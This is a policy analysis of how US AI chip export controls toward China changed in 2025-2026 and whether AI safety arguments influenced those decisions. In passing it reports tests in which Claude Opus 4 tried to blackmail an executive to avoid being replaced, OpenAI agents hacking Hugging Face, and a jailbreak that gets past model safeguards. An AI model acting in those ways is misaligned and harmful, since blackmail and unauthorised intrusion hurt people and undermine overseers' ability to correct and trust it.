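After his November trip to Asia, Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would also accept selling it no chips at all. In a Fox News interview that week, reported by CNA, he suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. His administration had so far turned down Nvidia's request to sell them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

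A delay of two or three years would keep China from owning the best individual chips, but developers train models on clusters, and a buyer can make up for older chips by using more of them. If IFP is right that H200s make training only about 50 percent more expensive, a rich company or a government subsidy could cover the difference. The volume cap would then do much more than the age of the chips to protect the American lead. In 2026, Beijing's import policy held sales well below the cap.

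## Did safety arguments count when the controls were reversed?

At least in public, the officials who reversed the chip controls heard much more about China's army, Huawei and the supply of chips for American companies than about AI escaping human control. Witnesses raised that danger in Congress in June 2025, less than three weeks before Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. But the best-known letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop the sales did not mention it, and Nvidia and David Sacks mostly used fear of AI to discredit people who wanted tighter rules. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing three chip bills that their supporters defended on security grounds.

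### What opponents of the sales argued

#### The hearing of June 2025

At a hearing on 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group AI Policy Network; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI that had escaped human control, an unusual topic for a hearing about China. TheZvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes an account that called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held.

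Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races: one with China for commercial and military advantage, and one of "humanity against time", towards a superintelligence that people might lose control of. To address the danger of losing control, he wanted a classified testing programme and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a narrow dialogue with China. He discussed chips mostly as part of the race with China, and cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 of them there in 2024.

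Beall came close to the lead-time argument once, when a congressman asked whether state AI laws would slow the country down. He replied that what matters is the relative speed of the US and China. With federal safeguards in place, he said, "we can still accelerate", and the US could also "slow China down and maintain that delta". By this argument, a country can accept some rules if it holds its rival back. But Beall expected American developers to keep accelerating, so he was not proposing that they use any of the lead to slow down.

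Clark connected misalignment to chips more directly. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new system would replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark wrote that models from every major lab behave similarly when tested, and that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". His first recommendation was to strengthen the chip controls.

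On this reasoning, the controls reduce the risk of misaligned models in China, whatever American developers do with their lead. Clark never says in his statement that those developers need more time. He also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, six weeks after the government announced it would drop the rule containing those restrictions.

Misuse took up more of his statement. DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused only 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. But R1 scored about 22 out of 100 on tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. So in mid-2025 the American model was more capable, and R1 was worrying mainly because it had so few safeguards.

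Representative Johnson, a Republican, then told Clark that safety and speed seemed to conflict, and asked how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances of winning. The lead-time argument was an obvious answer. Amodei had made it to Schneider earlier that year, saying that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety. Clark instead said that Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off, and that safety would help sell AI as airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars. If so, a developer doesn't need a lead to be careful. Mahnken, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, answered "Absolutely" and said he worried more that the country would move too slowly.

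#### The letters to Lutnick

The committee does not decide on export licences. Lutnick's department does, so letters to him are a better guide to what the decision-makers heard. On 28 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, twenty former officials and policy experts asked him to stop the H20 sales again. They gave four reasons in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025):

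- The H20 is very good at inference, so it would support China's next generation of frontier AI.
- It takes components and factory capacity that could go into chips for American developers.
- China's military would use the chips and the models that run on them.
- The reversal would weaken export controls as a tool of foreign policy.

These are military, economic and diplomatic reasons. The letter does not mention misalignment or misuse by terrorists or criminals, and it ends by calling the decision a question of national security.

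The signatories were right that the H20 was a serious chip. They put Chinese orders at $16 billion, or about 1.3 million H20s at an assumed $12,000 each. That many H20s would match about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.6 million in memory speed, which often limits inference.

The supply argument is awkward for people who worry about misalignment, because the frontier may advance faster if a chip that China doesn't get goes to an American developer. Brad Carson, the first signatory, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI but recommended the rule partly because it would help AI companies go faster. In September he argued that the US can't use a chip sold abroad "to accelerate American R&D and economic growth", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*.

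On 18 July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also wrote to Lutnick, citing an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. The committee concluded that banning the H20 was unlikely to shift demand to Chinese chips, because Chinese manufacturers couldn't match Nvidia's scale. *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) condemned the use of controls as leverage in trade talks.

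The committee and the twenty experts both cited "The H20 Problem", an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress. The experts relied on it for the claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference, and Tim Fist, who co-wrote it, also signed their letter. The institute's later case against selling the H200 was about computing power, prices and Huawei's output. All of these figures could be used to argue for more time for alignment research or for winning a war.

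Opponents of the sales made much the same case in 2026. In January FDD (2026), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a lack of advanced chips was the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States. David Feith, who had signed the letter to Lutnick, spoke to senators in June about preserving "technological, economic, and national-security advantages" (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

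Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a hearing that the controls "have bought us some time" and that the question was how to use it. Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* quotes him saying this right after he described China's attempt to build its own chip industry. Like Buchanan, he was probably thinking about how to stay ahead.

#### Why they talked about security

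Most of these people probably meant what they wrote. The twenty signatories included a retired admiral, a former National Security Agency lawyer and the economic nationalist Oren Cass, and a joint letter contains only what all its signatories accept.

Supporters of the controls also adapted their case to the people in power. Clark and FDD credited Trump's first administration with starting the controls. In Congress, supporters of the GAIN AI Act chose an "America first" framing to appeal to the administration, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). The Act would have given American buyers priority for chips.

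Fear of being called a "doomer" may also have played a part, though Clark and Beall talked openly about loss of control in June 2025. Amodei used both security and safety arguments at the start of 2026. At Davos in January, he made a security argument by comparing selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he made a safety argument, describing a buffer that democracies could use to proceed more carefully. The nuclear comparison made a better headline, but it leaves out the safety argument, which most needs explaining.

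This makes the government's decisions harder to interpret. Lutnick can't have weighed and rejected the lead-time argument if nobody presented it to him. The letter from the twenty experts didn't include it, though someone may have raised it in private.

### How Nvidia and Sacks replied

Nvidia answered the economic argument in a statement to Tom's Hardware, saying that its worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" (*'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* also called the shortage nonexistent, but cited Nvidia as evidence. Clark had told the June hearing that for two and a half years every frontier company had underestimated how much compute it needed. Nvidia's statement did not settle whether American customers faced a shortage, because the company could fill every American order in turn and still leave customers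 waiting.

Huang answered the military argument in a CNN interview in July 2025, saying that China's army would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. But Alibaba and Tencent have the same reason to avoid those chips, and the case for selling them assumed that Chinese companies would come to depend on Nvidia.

Nvidia treated the safety argument differently, calling the AI diffusion rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" in the same statement. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* (New York Times, 2025) reported that the company was portraying limits proposed by Republicans as left-wing paranoia. That charge fits poorly with Jim Banks, the Indiana senator behind the GAIN AI Act, who defended his bill on Steve Bannon's podcast as a way to keep American chips from the country's enemies. The "science fiction" label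 doesn't fit the diffusion rule either, since the rule's preamble never mentions AI escaping human control.

On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied to a post by Clark, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Sacks was complaining about state AI laws, which he said were hurting start-ups.

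Anthropic's leaders replied by stressing how much they agreed with the government. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Vance had told the Paris AI summit in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

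In March 2026, after leaving his post, Sacks extended the charge to chips. He said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", which would protect big companies from new competitors (MRC Free Speech America (2026)). This worry is reasonable for licences to release models, because a start-up has less money for lawyers than Anthropic does, but it is much less convincing for chip exports. An American start-up needs no export licence to buy chips at home, and might even get them sooner if there were fewer foreign buyers.

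Anthropic's commercial interest in the controls does not affect whether Clark's account of the blackmail tests is right. In these exchanges, neither Nvidia nor Sacks discussed whether a misaligned model could be dangerous or whether a lead would help anyone prevent the harm.

### What Congress did

Lawmakers tried to attach most of their chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

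| Bill | What it would do | Main purpose | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on AI chips before sales to China | Put American companies first | Dropped in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Stop smuggling | Cleared for the defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access | Keep the best chips from China | Cleared for the defence bill |
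| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking tools, including those made by allies | Slow China's chip production | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over renting | Close the renting loophole | Not law |

#### GAIN AI

In November 2025, the White House asked Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act. Huang met Trump soon afterwards and argued against the act, calling it "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule. Lawmakers removed it from the defence bill soon after the meeting, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

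On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill.

#### The bills of 2026

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed that same day to include the three later bills in the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. The bills had already got through the stage at which the administration usually lobbies for final changes, but Congress still had to pass the package.

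*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would have banned the most advanced chips permanently. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months for Blackwell-class chips. Trump had suggested selling Blackwell to China in two or three years, so an 18-month ban might not block anything he planned. The act's provisions against remote access could give BIS some of the legal authority it had sought in the Remote Access Security Act. BIS issued a remote access rule without that authority. WilmerHale notes that the rule's threshold is less than half the amount a company could buy without a licence as a small order under the diffusion rule.

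The chip companies and their supporters kept some influence. The MATCH Act's drafters had planned to stop toolmakers such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but settled for requiring permission. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that Congress should pass the defence bill without the chip measures, to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

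An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to use software that can track a chip's location. The Chip Security Act may be the most useful of these bills for AI safety, because inspectors would need records of where chips are to check any future limit on training. But its supporters wanted it to stop smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, who backed all three bills, said each exported chip should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to".

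#### Safety in other bills

Many members of Congress worried about dangerous AI. Krishnamoorthi said at the June 2025 hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. According to the Office of Rep. Min, Eli Crane, a Republican, asked a panel of experts in 2026 whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" in the AI race.

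That November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill to make companies disclose more when AI systems help build their successors.

These efforts deal with American developers, while the chip bills deal with China. The Biden administration had kept the two subjects apart in much the same way. The lead-time argument depends on addressing both together, but none of the chip bills, as Eastland and Lau and colleagues describe them, would require an American developer to do anything with a longer lead.

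### What moved the government in November 2026?

The remote access rule came at the end of a year with several alarming AI incidents, and in the middle of a spying scandal. Either could have caused the government to tighten the controls.

By spring the administration had become more willing to talk about dangerous AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted in May that Sacks had left. It predicted that people who wanted faster AI development would lose influence and that a push for tighter chip controls would follow.

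On 12 June BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. BIS cited a possible jailbreak that would get round the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had also regulated model exports, but the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls.

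The order shows that the Trump administration could act very quickly on a worry about misuse, even against an American company. But the order affected only models. BIS had already approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers, and Kessler reportedly kept pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, four more months passed before the chip rules became stricter.

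The Megaspeed scandal was much closer in time to the remote access rule. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. BIS announced the rule 17 days later. Earlier in November Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over the Commerce Department's reluctance to act against Megaspeed, according to CNN reporting carried in Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips*. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

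The scandal probably weakened the Commerce Department's resistance to new restrictions rather than creating the idea for the rule. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative Jamieson Greer had already been pushing for restrictions, and the department had opposed them for some time. The rule's contents also fit a case like Megaspeed's. BIS restricted renting to Chinese companies and put Singapore and Malaysia under closer control, but did nothing about safety testing or the theft of model weights.

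The congressional elections of 3 November make it harder to separate the causes. Democrats won both chambers and promised to investigate the chip sales, so officials had another reason to look tougher. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Fear of AI may have contributed indirectly. But people can also dislike data centres because of electricity prices or jobs, and the poll doesn't show that they wanted fewer chips in China.

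### Five explanations for the reversals

The record can support or weaken five explanations of how much safety counted. Each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety was never a government reason | Safety policy changes without affecting chip policy |
| Safety was a reason but lost | Officials admit a cost to safety, object on that ground or try to make up for it |
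| Officials wanted the same lead and disagreed about means | Decisions follow the evidence about Huawei and the market |
| Trade bargaining decided | Decisions follow talks with China |
| Company lobbying decided | Decisions follow Nvidia's access to the president |

#### Safety was never a reason

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting requirements for AI developers. Less than three months later, his administration tightened the chip controls by stopping H20 sales. If the controls had depended on the safety concerns behind Biden's order, they should have been loosened.

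The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treated chip controls and AI safety separately. It justified denying adversaries advanced compute by citing geostrategic competition and national security, and it recommended location checks on chips and new controls on parts for chipmaking tools. It also supported research into how AI systems work and how to control them, but did not present chip controls as a way to gain time for that research. The government published the plan nine days after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, so even the plan's security reasons did not prevent the sale of a chip that was very useful for inference.

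This explanation fits the public record well for misalignment and the chip controls, but it goes too far if it includes misuse. BIS gave misuse as a reason for the diffusion rule, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic was also based on concerns about misuse.

#### Safety was a reason but lost

There are some signs that safety arguments about misuse counted. When BIS allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, it excluded buyers working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Officials were apparently aware of a danger and tried to limit it while letting the sales go ahead. But when they dropped the diffusion rule, they did not answer its point about time for safety measures, as they naturally would have if they had weighed that point.

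The public record contains no such compromise over misalignment and no objection from a senior official on those grounds. Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about Megaspeed and how to treat China. Internal documents could still show that someone raised misalignment and lost.

#### The same lead by different means

This explanation fits what the administration refused to sell. Trump approved the H200 but repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips or their successors. Sacks and his critics both said they wanted America to lead, but disagreed about whether chip sales would hold Huawei back or help China catch up.

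If the argument for keeping China dependent on American technology had decided policy, new evidence about Huawei should have mattered. Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips, which he gave Congress in June 2025, suggested that Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon. The government still approved H20 sales the next month. BIS later kept approving H200 sales while Beijing blocked most of the chips, although blocked chips could not keep China dependent. Some officials may have sincerely believed in the strategy, but it does not explain the timing of their decisions well. Even the officials who agreed that America needed a lead did not publicly describe it as a chance to slow down.

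#### Trade bargaining

The H20 decision is the strongest evidence for this explanation. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) reported that Lutnick said the sales were part of negotiations over rare earths. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks objected to that link. In November 2026, Trump defended the delay in acting against Megaspeed by saying that otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China."

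Trade with China does not explain why the government dropped the diffusion rule, whose new limits applied mainly to countries other than China. It also does not explain the remote access rule, which took effect on the day Trump met Xi, because a government basing its decisions on the talks would have waited at least a week.

#### Company lobbying

Nvidia's lobbying could explain several of the decisions. The company attacked the diffusion rule before the administration dropped it, and Huang lobbied Trump before the H20 and H200 approvals. Phenomenal World (2025) credits Huang personally with persuading Trump to lift the H20 ban. The most striking case is the GAIN AI Act, which was dropped after he visited Washington, although the White House already opposed the bill before he arrived.

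But Nvidia did not always win. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, which cost the company billions of dollars, and Trump refused to let it sell the B30A that November. The events of November 2026 are also mixed evidence. The rule came three days after Huang resigned, when Nvidia was at its weakest. Trump and Vance then pressed the board to take him back, which it did on 23 November, but the rule stayed in force.

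Lobbying and the trade talks may also have worked together. Nvidia could have persuaded Trump that a chip was safe to sell, and negotiators could then have offered it to Beijing. The public record doesn't show which mattered more in July 2025, because both the lobbying and the talks over magnets came before the approval.

Anthropic, the company most associated with AI safety, lobbied as well, for tighter controls. If money and access decided these cases, Anthropic lost because it had less of both than Nvidia. That doesn't fit the picture of a powerful safety lobby that Sacks and Nvidia presented.
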